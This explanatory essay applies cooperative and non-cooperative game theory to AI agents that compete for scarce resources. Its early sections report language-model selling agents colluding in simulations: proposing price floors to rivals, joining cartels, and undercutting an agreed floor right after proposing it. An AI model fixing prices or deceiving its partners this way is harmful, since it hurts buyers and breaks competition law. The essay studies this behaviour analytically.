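# Coalitions, cartels and defection among AI agents competing for scarce resources

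## Agents, scarce resources and two kinds of agreement

AI agents that sell in the same market can often message one another, and some use the messages to keep prices up. In a simulated auction described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a seller run by the language model DeepSeek R1 wrote to its rivals: "Set min ask 66 to maintain profit. Cost 65. Avoid undercutting." In another game, a seller proposed asking prices of 67, 68 and 68 for the round's three sellers and asked the others to agree.

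A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate their actions or pool their resources. Economists have long studied coalitions among firms, mostly with tools from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Members of a coalition gain by acting together against outsiders, but a member often gains even more by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Much of the theory deals with that temptation.

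Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, define an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals. A language model alone only turns one text into another. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software: a memory that stores notes and feeds them back to the model, a planning step, tools such as email or a payment account, and a module that carries out the chosen action. The model reads the state of the market and writes an instruction, the software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as new text. A selling agent can repeat this loop for a simulated year without a person choosing any of its prices.

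Some groups of agents have nothing to bargain over. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether each agent can pursue its own objective even when it conflicts with those of the other agents or of the platform. Three sellers would pass even if each had the same instruction to maximise its own profit. Lee and colleagues also require autonomy, so they exclude trading programs that rigidly execute a strategy written in advance, because the firms made the decisions. On that view, a cartel among such programs would be a cartel among the firms.

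A resource is scarce between agents when they want more of it in total than there is and what one takes is unavailable to the others. Customers are scarce, since a tourist who buys water from one vending machine will not buy another bottle from the machine beside it. Capacity is also scarce. Lee and colleagues give the example of appointment slots, which the agents of well-resourced users might monopolise. Agents on a shared cluster compete for computing power, and one agent's long job delays the others. Money is a special case because it buys the other resources and one agent can hand it to another.

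Scarcity alone does not make it worthwhile for everyone to cooperate. If five agents compete for a fixed pot of 100 credits, and competing costs them nothing, all five together can still win no more than 100. A coalition of three can gain, but only by leaving less for the other two. Sellers, by contrast, can all gain by competing less, because competition drives down the price and reduces their combined profit.

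### What agents need in order to form coalitions

Agents that want to act together have to learn what the others are willing to do. The simplest way is to send messages, since a seller can name a price floor in one line of text. But a seller that sees its rivals' prices can also raise its own without sending a message and wait for the others to follow, which economists call tacit collusion. Lee and colleagues cite work in which language-model agents colluded tacitly and divided up markets without being explicitly instructed to.

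Transfers matter when the plan that is best for the group is bad for one of its members. Suppose three sellers would earn the most in total if the one with the highest costs stopped selling. To win that seller's cooperation, the others have to offer it a side payment, which is a transfer of money or resources. The agents therefore need accounts from which they can pay one another. Without them, they can only adopt plans that leave each member better off from its own sales, such as giving each seller its own street.

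A promise about next week's price is unreliable if nobody will remember who broke it. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the surrounding software stores it, so whoever builds the agent decides how long it can remember a breach or a favour and respond to it. If an agent's notes omit a rival's breach, the agent can't take that breach into account the next time they deal with each other.

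Agents can use their memory of a competitor's conduct only if they can recognize that competitor later. An agent that closes its account and returns under a new name leaves its record behind. Designers can also give agents lasting names but hide which model is behind each one. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a vending-machine simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The models could email each other under human names, and each knew that its competitors were models but not which model had which name. Each could therefore keep a record of a competitor's conduct during the game but could not use prior knowledge of a particular model.

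Agents may have all of these means and still use them badly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a well-defined request and return a result. They struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Rival sellers are peers of this kind, so agents may not form every coalition that would benefit them.

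### Binding and non-binding agreements

An agreement is binding if something other than the parties' own will enforces it, such as a court. Among software agents, the enforcer may also be a platform that rejects any offer below the agreed price, or a program that holds each member's deposit and returns it only to those who kept the agreement. A non-binding agreement lasts only while each party prefers to keep it. The vending-machine agents had only non-binding agreements. According to the account quoted in Reece (2026), they agreed to sell for no less than $2.15, and the model that had proposed this floor immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

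Courts will generally enforce a contract for the sale of a business, but in most countries they will not enforce an agreement between competitors to fix prices, which competition law forbids. Sellers who want higher prices can thus often bind themselves by merging, if the authorities allow it, but if they stay separate they have to rely on the agreement remaining in each seller's interest. A platform's rules can change this. Lee and colleagues include in such rules what actions are permitted, what information is visible, how conflicts are settled and what follows from a violation. For instance, a rule that made every price visible to every seller would help a cartel notice a breach, even if it punished nobody.

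Game theory has a branch for each kind of agreement. Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding. Theorists start from the amount each possible coalition can secure and study how its members might divide it. Non-cooperative game theory doesn't assume that agreements are binding. It models each agent's choices separately, and an agreement lasts only if the agents have their own interest in keeping it. The names are a little misleading, since non-cooperative theory also explains a good deal about cooperation.

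A market with two sellers shows why the difference matters. The price equals 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing, so each seller's profit is its output times the price. For the moment, each seller may produce either 3 units or 4. If both produce 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If one produces 4 while the other produces 3, the price falls to 5, and the larger producer earns 20 and the smaller 15. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

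| | Rival produces 3 | Rival produces 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller produces 3 | Seller 18, rival 18 | Seller 15, rival 20 |
| Seller produces 4 | Seller 20, rival 15 | Seller 16, rival 16 |

Suppose the two sellers have promised each other to produce 3. If its rival keeps the promise, a seller earns 20 by producing 4 and 18 by producing 3. If its rival produces 4, the seller earns 16 by also producing 4 and 15 by producing 3. Producing 4 earns more in either case, so both sellers do it and earn 16 each instead of 18. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects held in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent.

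The outcome in which both produce 4 is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing only its own choice. A seller that went back to 3 by itself would drop from 16 to 15. Both would gain if they could move to 3 together, each sure that the other would do so, but the definition considers only one agent's change at a time. An equilibrium may therefore be a poor result for everyone in it.

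Suppose a platform now fines a seller 3 for producing 4 after promising to produce 3. Breaking the promise then yields 17 against a rival that keeps its promise and 13 against one that does not. Keeping it still yields 18 and 15, so both sellers now prefer to keep their word. An agreement does not need very harsh enforcement to bind. Here any fine above 2, the most a seller can gain by a breach, is enough, provided the platform detects every breach.

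All of this assumes that the agents aim only to make money. Language models also have dispositions from training, which can outweigh a prompt's instruction to seek profit. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, while its successor Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey covers models that are now old, add that a model's strategic choices vary with the context in which it encounters the game. A Nash equilibrium is a prediction about agents with given aims, so a model that departs from it may have reasoned badly or had different aims.

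### A market with three sellers

The rest of the theory uses the same market, with three sellers who can each choose any output. The price is still 12 minus total output, and production still costs nothing. The scarce resource is the buyers' willingness to pay, since each unit one seller adds lowers the price for all three.

If a seller produces q and its rivals together produce R, the price is 12 − R − q and the seller's profit is q × (12 − R − q). The two factors add up to 12 − R, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The seller's best output is therefore q = (12 − R) / 2, half of what its rivals leave.

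With three separate sellers, each has two rivals. If all produce the same amount, R = 2q, so q = (12 − 2q) / 2, which gives q = 3. Total output is 9, the price is 3 and each seller earns 9. This is a Nash equilibrium. A seller that raises its output to 4 lowers the price to 2, and one that cuts its output to 2 raises the price to 4, but either way it earns only 8. With two sellers, R = q, so each produces 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. The equilibrium at 4 in the earlier example therefore does not depend on restricting sellers to 3 or 4 units. A single seller has no rivals, so R = 0, and it produces 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36.

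| Separate sellers | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Profit of all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

Three sellers acting separately earn 9 each, or 27 in total. The most that any arrangement can earn from this market at a single price is 36, so a coalition of all three can gain an extra 9 in total to divide among its members. An equal division of the 36 would give each seller 12, but any division that gives every seller more than 9 is better for all of them than competing. Two of the three might still do better by breaking away, unless the division is in the core, which is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving.

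The buyers lose more than the sellers gain. When the price rises from 3 to 6, the buyers' benefit, measured as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 40.5 to 18. The sellers gain 9 of the 22.5 that the buyers lose. The other 13.5 disappears because it came from sales that no longer take place.

Economists call this the Cournot model, and competition in it is relatively mild. Its sellers choose quantities, whereas the auction and vending-machine agents named prices. If three sellers of identical goods chose prices instead, and each could serve the whole market, each would have reason to undercut the others until the price fell to cost, which is zero here. They would earn nothing by competing, so they would gain the full 36 by acting together.

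### Coalition, cartel, merger and team

The sellers can pursue the 36 in several ways, which differ in who decides and who keeps the money. "Coalition" is the broad term for any set of agents that coordinate or pool resources, including buyers who bid together or users who share computing time.

A cartel is a coalition of sellers or buyers that stay separate but agree on prices, quantities or shares of the market. In the three-seller market, the members might agree to produce 2 units each, which brings the price to 6 and gives each a profit of 12. Each member still sets its own output and keeps its own takings, so it is tempted to break the agreement, as in the two-seller game.

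In a merger, the sellers become one business, and a single decision-maker sets its output at 6. The former owners receive cash or shares in it, and nobody inside it can profit by undercutting the others. The owners do the difficult bargaining before they sign the contract, when they settle what each business is worth.

A team of agents working for one owner may look like a coalition because its agents exchange messages and divide up work. Lee and colleagues describe a software project with a planner agent, an executor agent and a reviewer agent, which have different functions but no objectives of their own. Such agents have no gains to divide among themselves. If one company ran all three sellers and told each to maximise the company's total profit, they would produce 6 units in total, and no seller would need persuading or paying.

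Agents with the same owner can still be rivals. If the company told each agent to maximise the takings of its own machine, the three would again compete the price down to 3, at their owner's expense. Agents that run on the same underlying model can be rivals too. If three copies of one model work for three different owners, and each is told to earn as much as possible for its owner, they can form a cartel, and any one of them can cheat on it.

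## How a coalition divides its gains, and when no division is stable

The three sellers can earn 36 together and only 27 in competition, but they still have to agree on how to divide the 36. If one demands 20, the other two will compare the remaining 16 with what they could earn without that seller. Game theorists describe such alternatives with a characteristic function v, which assigns to every possible coalition S a number v(S), the total its members can secure by themselves. Three agents can form seven coalitions: each agent alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together, which is called the grand coalition, N.

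In the three-seller market, v is 9 for a single seller, 16 for a pair and 36 for all three. A pair that acts as one business competes with the one remaining seller, and each side earns 16. A single seller earns 9 only if the other two compete separately, because a coalition's earnings in a market depend on what outsiders do. The standard theory ignores this dependence. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, notes that the theory assumes outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from achieving its value. In its simplest form, the theory also assumes that members can pay one another freely, so they can divide v(S) however they like.

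### The core and the Shapley value

If x(i) is the share of agent i, a division of the total is in the core when two conditions hold:

- the shares of all the agents add up to v(N);
- for every coalition S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S).

If a coalition's members together receive less than v(S), they can leave and divide v(S) so that each gains. In the seller market, a stable division must therefore give each seller at least 9 and each pair at least 16. Meeting the first condition also meets the second, since two sellers with at least 9 each have at least 18. The core therefore contains every division of the 36 that gives each seller at least 9, such as 12 each, or 18 for one seller and 9 for each of the others. A division that gives one seller 20 is not in the core, because it leaves 16 for the other two, and at least one of them would do better alone.

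The core thus rules out some divisions without choosing among the rest. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that always gives a single division. Suppose three purchasing agents, A, B and C, buy computing time from the same provider, which gives larger discounts on larger orders. None of them saves anything alone. A and B together save 60 credits, A and C save 40, B and C save 20, and all three save 120. An equal division of 40 each is in the core, but A can object that each pair it belongs to saves more than B and C do. Under Shapley's rule, each agent receives the average amount it adds to the coalition's savings as the agents join one at a time, taken over all possible orders of joining.

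| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The average is the agent's Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For n agents, the formula is

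Shapley value of i = sum over all S containing i of [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S. With three agents it is 1/6 for a pair and 1/3 for the grand coalition, so A's value is 60/6 + 40/6 + 100/3 = 50.

Shapley derived the rule from four requirements, and no other rule meets them all. The agents must divide the whole of v(N). Two agents that contribute the same to every coalition must receive the same amount. An agent that contributes nothing to any coalition must receive nothing. When two games are combined, each agent must receive the sum of what it would receive in the two games separately. Serrano regards this last requirement as more of a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness.

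In the purchasing example, each agent adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Theorists call such games convex, and Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the Shapley value of a convex game lies at the centre of the core. The agents can therefore divide their gains in a way that is both stable and proportioned to their contributions. In some voting games, no such division exists.

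Calculating exact Shapley values requires knowing what every coalition is worth, and ten agents can form 1,023 of them. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) proposes estimating the values to decide which language-model agents to call on for a task. In a simulation with eight candidate agents, a simpler rule, which adds an agent only if it contributes more than it costs, achieved 99.5% of the best possible result with about two agents per task. Calling on all eight achieved 38.8%. The simulation did not use language models, and the simpler rule's score fell as low as 66% when the estimates were noisy or the agents' contributions did not diminish as the coalition grew. A single orchestrator also makes all the choices in this design, so the agents do not compete over shares.

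### Three agents and a majority rule

Suppose that A, B and C share a computing cluster, and that any two of them can vote to allocate all of its time. Call the whole of the time 1. Then v is 1 for every pair and for all three, and 0 for a single agent. A division in the core would have to satisfy

x(A) + x(B) ≥ 1, x(A) + x(C) ≥ 1 and x(B) + x(C) ≥ 1.

Each share appears twice in these three conditions, so adding the conditions gives twice the sum of the shares on the left and 3 on the right. The shares must therefore sum to at least 1.5. Since there is only 1 to divide, the core is empty.

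If the core is empty, then whatever division the agents agree on, two of them can find another that both prefer. For example, if A and B agree to take half each, C gets nothing and is willing to offer B more than half for its vote.

| Offer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree to split equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C offers B 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A offers C 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B offers A 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

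Each offer makes both the excluded agent and its new partner better off, and after three offers the agents are back where they started. An equal division among all three, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is also unstable even though it is the Shapley value, because any two agents would rather exclude the third and take half each.

The agents could stop the cycle if the first pair to agree signed a binding contract. They would then race to sign, and the characteristic function doesn't predict which pair would form, because it treats all three agents alike. The same problem arises in larger groups. Serrano describes a parliament with one party of 35 seats and five of 13, where 51 seats make a majority. If the five small parties share the gains equally, each gets 1/5. The large party can then offer two of them 1/3 each and keep 1/3 for itself. The other three parties would get nothing, so they have a reason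 to make another offer.

A small change in the rule removes the cycle. Suppose that no allocation passes without A's consent, perhaps because A's owner holds the account that pays for the cluster. The pair of B and C is now worth 0, while A with either of them is still worth 1. If A and B split the time equally, C can offer to accept 0.4 and leave A with 0.6. B can then offer to accept 0.3, and B and C will keep underbidding each other until A has everything. The division (1, 0, 0) is in the core because any coalition that improved on it would have to include A and give A more than the 1 available.

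It is also the only division in the core. The shares of A and B must sum to at least 1, which leaves nothing for C, and the same condition on A and C leaves nothing for B. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) describes a larger game of this kind, in which a winning coalition needs two of three ordinary players and every one of the veto players. Every division in that game's core also gives the ordinary players nothing. B and C might do better by refusing separate offers and bargaining with A as a bloc. The core ignores this because B and C are worth 0 without A, so they would gain nothing by leaving.

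The Shapley value of the veto game is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A turns a losing coalition into a winning one whenever it arrives second or third, while B or C does so only when it arrives second, just after A. B and C receive a share because A needs a partner. But this division isn't stable, because A and B together would receive only 5/6 and could leave and take 1. Agents that want to reward contribution may need a way to commit to such a division before the bidding starts.

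### The condition for a stable division

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 found the exact condition under which a core exists. It concerns schedules in which each agent can divide its working time among several coalitions. A coalition that operates for half the time, with all its members present, earns half its value. The core contains at least one division if and only if no such schedule earns more in total than the grand coalition does working full time.

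In symbols, give each coalition S a weight w(S) of at least 0, the fraction of time for which it operates. The weights are balanced if, for every agent i, the weights of all the coalitions containing i add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if

sum over all S of w(S) × v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced set of weights. One half of the proof takes a few lines. If a division is in the core, each coalition's members receive at least v(S) between them. Multiply each of these conditions by w(S) and add them all up. Every agent's share then appears on the left with a total weight of exactly 1, so the left side equals v(N), and the right side is the sum in the formula. The converse, that the core is non-empty whenever every schedule passes, follows from the theory of linear programming.

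In the majority game, each of the three pairs could operate half the time. Every agent belongs to two pairs, so its time is fully used, and the pairs earn 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 in total. This is more than the 1 that all three agents earn together, so the core is empty. If A has a veto, the same schedule earns only 1, because the pair of B and C earns nothing. In the seller market, it earns 24, less than the 36 that all three earn together.

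The condition also shows how much a pair can be worth before no division is stable. Suppose a single agent is worth nothing, each pair is worth p, and all three together are worth 1. The core is non-empty only if 3p/2 is at most 1, so p can be at most 2/3. If every pair can secure more than two-thirds of the total without the third agent, any division leaves at least one pair that would do better on its own.

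Shapley and Shubik used the condition to show that a market always has a core, or stable division, if its traders start with stocks of goods, can exchange them for one another or for money, and value a mix of two bundles at least as highly as the average of the two. The same is true of any smaller market made up of some of those traders. Agents that only swap computing time for data should therefore be able to find terms that no subgroup can improve on. The cycle arises when a subgroup can seize what belongs to everyone, as two voters can on the shared cluster. The result does not cover sellers who can raise prices by restricting output, because a coalition's earnings then depend on what its rivals do.

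### What to expect when the core is empty

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory of cooperative games in 1944, knew that the core is often empty, so they looked instead for a set of divisions that is stable as a whole. One division dominates another if some coalition can secure it without outside help and every member of that coalition gets more from it. As Forgó (2004) explains in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, no division in a stable set dominates another in the set, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it.

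For the majority game, one stable set consists of (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Moving from the first division to the second would benefit only C, which can win nothing alone, so neither dominates the other. In any division outside the set, at least two agents get less than half, and they can both gain by taking half each. C can tempt B away from the first division by offering it 0.6, but this would leave C with 0.4 and A with nothing. A and C would then both gain by taking half each, leaving B with nothing, so B has a reason to refuse the offer if it foresees this.

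Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a standard of behaviour in a society. If agents follow the standard of equal splits, two of them will form a pair and divide the gains equally, with bargaining skill or chance deciding which two. The same game has other stable sets, including one in which C always gets 0.1 and A and B divide the remaining 0.9 in any way. The theory therefore allows both a society that treats its members alike and one that permanently singles out C, and it gives no basis for predicting which will arise.

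Some games have no stable set. Forgó reports that every game with up to four players has one, but in 1968 William Lucas found a ten-player game that does not. Shapley and Shubik showed that the same problem can arise in an ordinary-looking market by constructing one with ten traders and ten goods. Lucas's game does have a core, so even when agents have no stable set, there may be individual divisions that no coalition can improve on for its own members. In convex games, the core is the only stable set.

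Another way to get a prediction is to specify who may make an offer and when. David Baron and John Ferejohn did this in 1989 for legislatures that divide a budget. In the simplest version of their model, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the members vote on it. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise a proposer is again chosen at random, and each delay multiplies the budget's value to the members by a factor δ between 0 and 1. δ is closer to 1 when the members are more patient.

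With three equally patient agents, each can expect 1/3 on average from a new round, so each will accept δ/3 now. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers δ/3 to one agent, nothing to the other, and keeps 1 − δ/3. If δ is 0.9, the shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Excluding the third agent fits the political scientist William Riker's principle that winning coalitions are no larger than necessary. The offers do not cycle, because the excluded agent cannot make a counter-offer before the vote.

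These shares follow if agents ignore how others behaved in earlier rounds. Agents with a record of past offers could punish a greedy proposer, which makes many other divisions possible.

Under the same assumption, the order of proposals can matter even more than the right to make one. Suppose the agents know that A proposes first, then B, then C, then A again. If A's proposal fails, B will need one other vote and will offer A a share to get it, because C proposes next and would ask for more. C therefore expects nothing from B's turn and will vote for A's proposal in return for almost nothing, so A keeps practically everything, however patient the others are.

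Patience can even hurt an agent. If proposers are again picked by chance, and δ is 0.9 for A but 0.6 for B and C, then A will accept no less than about 0.23, while B and C will each accept about 0.22. Because A requires slightly more, B and C always seek each other's vote instead, and A receives something only when it is the proposer. On average A gets 0.26, while its less patient rivals get 0.37 each.

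The same agents divide the gains differently under a different bargaining procedure. Serrano describes one by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a proposal passes only if everyone accepts it, and a proposer whose offer fails may have to leave the game with nothing. The agents' average shares then equal their Shapley values, so in the majority game each expects 1/3. Among software agents, the platform's messaging and voting rules set the procedure, so whoever writes those rules can favour one agent without giving it extra votes.

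### Choosing partners when the shares are fixed

Agents often cannot negotiate their shares. For example, a platform may split a task's reward equally among team members, so an agent can only choose which team to join. Theorists model this choice as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to based only on who is in them. The outcome is a partition, which puts every agent in exactly one group, possibly alone.

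A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move by itself to another group or go alone. It is individually stable if no agent can gain from such a move without making some member of the group it joins worse off. It is core-stable if no set of agents could form a new group in which all of them are better off.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example of how these kinds of stability can differ. A strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25. Together they earn about 0.63, or 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one gains by leaving, so no partition is Nash-stable. Staying apart is still individually stable, because the strong agent would lose if the weak one joined, and core-stable, because the two would not both gain from teaming up. If a platform lets any agent join any team, the weak agent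 will keep joining the strong one and the strong one will keep leaving. Requiring newcomers to get the team's consent would end this cycle.

Hedonic games can cycle like the majority game, even though no money changes hands. Suppose A prefers working with B to working with C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. Each prefers either partner to working alone, but would rather work alone than in a group of three. If A and B pair up, B will leave for C. C will then leave for A, and A will go back to B.

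Guo and colleagues had language models play a hedonic game. Their six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, sorted themselves into groups to answer questions that called for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each skill. The value of a group with k members was

v(S) = (average over the three skills of the best score in the group) − 0.15 × k^1.3

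A coalition's value has two parts. The first rewards groups whose members are good at different things, and the second is a coordination penalty that grows faster than the group does. The members divide the value equally.

The researchers did not assume that the agents would always recognise the better group. They call an agent's preferences ε-rational if it prefers group S to group T whenever its share in S is larger by more than ε:

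v(S)/|S| > v(T)/|T| + ε implies that the agent prefers S to T.

When the difference is smaller than ε, the agent may choose either. Guo and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3.

In each episode, the agents saw a question and the current partition, and each stated whether it would rather be in another group. One agent moved per round. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds, when the researchers counted it as unstable. They ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions. One condition assigned agents at random, one assigned them by immediate gain, and one took a majority vote over several lines of reasoning. The other three used different prompts. One asked directly for a preference, and one asked the model to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought). The third, the researchers' own Coalition-of-Thought prompt,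 led the model through the members' skills, the gaps and overlaps between them, the expected performance and the cost of coordination.

| Prompting method | Nash-stable episodes | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Chain-of-thought | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends mainly on consistency. This explanation is plausible, if incomplete, since an agent that keeps changing its choice of group can't settle in one. In one unstable episode, an agent with a direct prompt repeatedly joined and left the same group.

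It is much less clear that the groups were stable under the researchers' own value function. In the paper's worked example with three agents, agent 1 has scores of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40. These average 0.46, so after the cost of 0.15, agent 1 is worth 0.31 alone. It gets 0.10 when paired with agent 2 and 0.02 in a group of three. The paper compares the pair with the group of three to show that a larger group can be worse for its members, but leaves out that agent 1 does about three times as well alone as in the pair.

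The same holds for the six agents in the experiment. By the formula, each is worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and gets at most 0.19 in any group, so the only Nash-stable partition has everybody working alone. Every agent loses more than 0.3 by being in a group. That is more than any of the estimated values of ε, so even agents with ε-rational preferences should have left their groups. Yet under the Coalition-of-Thought prompt, the groups had 2.1 members on average.

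The discrepancy arises because Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking each agent three times whether it would prefer each alternative group and taking the majority answer, rather than by applying the formula. The 73.2% is the share of episodes in which the agents stopped saying they wanted to move. The prompt listed the best scores in each group but left the agents to judge the cost of coordination, and they may have put it far lower than the formula does. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a structured prompt makes models' stated preferences steadier, but poor evidence that the models find coalitions that are stable given what their members earn.

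All three models also date from 2024, and Guo and colleagues expect newer ones to be more consistent but did not test any. More importantly for bargaining theory, the agents only declared preferences. They could not offer a partner a larger share, and an excluded agent could not outbid anyone. Experiments in which language-model agents can make and reject offers could show whether they would go round the majority cycle, settle on equal halves or let the first proposer take most of the pot.

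## Buying out rivals, alone or together

In a buyout, one agent pays a rival for its assets or for leaving the competition. The rival then has no further say, whereas agents that divide a joint gain have to keep dealing with one another. A seller that bought both its rivals in the three-seller market could produce 6 units and take the whole 36 without trusting anyone. However, each rival will compare the offer with what it could earn by refusing, and refusing can be very profitable if the other rival sells.

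The sellers are A, B and C. From here on, each profit figure is the total a seller will earn over the remaining life of the market, so profits can be compared directly with one-off purchase prices. We assume for now that a seller that sells its business never returns and that no new seller can enter.

### Why a merger of two sellers loses money

If A and B merge while C stays outside, two sellers remain and each earns 16. A and B together earned 18 before the merger, so they lose 2, while C earns 7 more without doing anything.

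Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, explain the loss in two steps. If C kept producing 3 units, the merged business would do best by producing half of the remaining 9, cutting its output from 6 units to 4.5. The price would rise from 3 to 4.5 and the business would earn 20.25, a gain of 2.25. But the higher price leads C to produce more. In the new equilibrium each side produces 4 units at a price of 4, and C's response costs the merged business 4.25.

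A and B would still earn 18 together if they kept producing 6 units and C kept producing 3. But their joint business could then earn more by cutting output to 4.5, and C can work this out in advance. If the business could fix its output at 6 and show C this before C chose, C could do no better than produce 3 units, and the merger would break even.

The loss does not depend on there being only three sellers. With n identical sellers, each earns 144/(n + 1)². If k of them merge, n − k + 1 sellers remain, so the merger pays only if

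144/(n − k + 2)² > k × 144/(n + 1)².

With five sellers, each earns 4. If four of them merge, they still earn 16 together, so they break even. Salant and colleagues show that in an industry of any size, a merger must include at least 80% of the sellers to break even. Among ten sellers, nine have to merge before they gain. Adding members can increase the loss. With twelve sellers, a merger of two loses 0.7 and a merger of seven loses 3.0. A merger of all the sellers always raises their total profit.

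The same arithmetic applies to a cartel that openly restricts its output while outsiders are free to respond. Salant and colleagues point out that such a cartel would be unstable in an unusually strong sense, because all its members would gain if it broke up. They leave open whether real firms make such mergers and lose money, or foresee the loss and stay separate. Alternatively, a firm shrewd enough to arrange a merger might not take its rivals' output as given afterwards, in which case the model describes the wrong kind of competition.

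### One buyer and two rivals

Suppose A offers to buy both B and C, and each decides without knowing the other's answer. If B expects C to sell, B can refuse and earn 16 as A's only competitor. The same is true of C, so A has to pay each of them 16. A's business then earns 36, but after paying 32 A keeps only 4, less than the 9 it earned before.

Economists call B's refusal a hold-out. The rival declines to sell because it would earn more as the only remaining competitor. Kamien and Zang (1990) concluded in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* that firms can monopolise an industry by buying one another only if there are relatively few of them. When one owner bids for all the others in a single round, monopolisation fails with as few as three firms.

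Buying only one rival, say C, does not help A either. C would earn 9 as one of three sellers if it refused A's offer, so it will accept a little over 9. A then earns 16 in competition with B and keeps just under 7 after paying C.

| Rivals A buys | Profit of all sellers | B and C receive in total | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 |
| C only | 32 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 7 |
| B and C | 36 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 4 |

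The sellers' total profit rises with each purchase, but A's part of it falls. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, found the same pattern in company takeovers, debt negotiations and the funding of public goods. In each, one party offers contracts to several others, and those who refuse benefit when the rest accept. The party making the offers keeps the total gain minus what each of the others could get by refusing alone. Each deal raises the price of the others, so this party tends to make fewer deals than would be best for the group.

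A buyer that owns nothing in the market does even worse, because it would have to buy all three businesses at 16 each, paying 48 for a monopoly worth 36. Mackay (1984), in *Mergers for Monopoly*, reached the same result for an industry in which a merged group sets the price and many small outsiders follow it. The outsiders sell as much as they like at the higher price, while the group must restrict its output to keep the price up. An outsider therefore earns more than the average member of the group, so a promoter who has to match an outsider's profit for every business it buys always loses money.

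Unlike A, a promoter in Mackay's model who already owns enough of the industry can gain from further purchases, because the promoter moves first. Suppose A can also commit to an output before its rivals choose theirs. Against two rivals, A produces 6 units and they produce 2 each, so the price is 2, A earns 12 and each rival earns 4. Against one rival, A again produces 6 and the rival produces 3, so A earns 18 and the rival earns 9. Holding out is now worth only 9, so A can buy both rivals for 18 and keep 18, more than the 12 it earned before. The rivals still gain more in proportion, since each one's payoff more than doubles while A's rises by half. Mackay likewise found that, for each business it owned at the start, the promoter gains less than the owners it buys from.

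### Buying rivals one at a time

If A can't commit to an output, it can still try to buy its rivals one at a time. Once C has sold, B would earn 16 by staying, so A can buy B for 16. That leaves A with 20 minus what it paid C. A gains if C accepts less than 11, and C would earn 9 without any buyout. A could therefore offer C 10, pay B 16 and keep 10.

Kamien and Zang showed in 1993 that a single buyer could monopolise a three-firm industry in this way, but not a larger one. Prokop (2005), in *Monopolization through acquisition*, doubts that it would work even with three. B and C are identical, and the one that sells first gets 10 while the other gets 16. Nothing in the model explains why either would agree to sell first.

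Prokop instead lets each rival decide by chance. If A offers both the price r and each sells with probability p, a rival is willing to leave its decision to chance only if selling and refusing are worth the same to it. Refusing yields 16 if the other sells and 9 if it doesn't, so

r = 16p + 9(1 − p), which gives p = (r − 9)/7.

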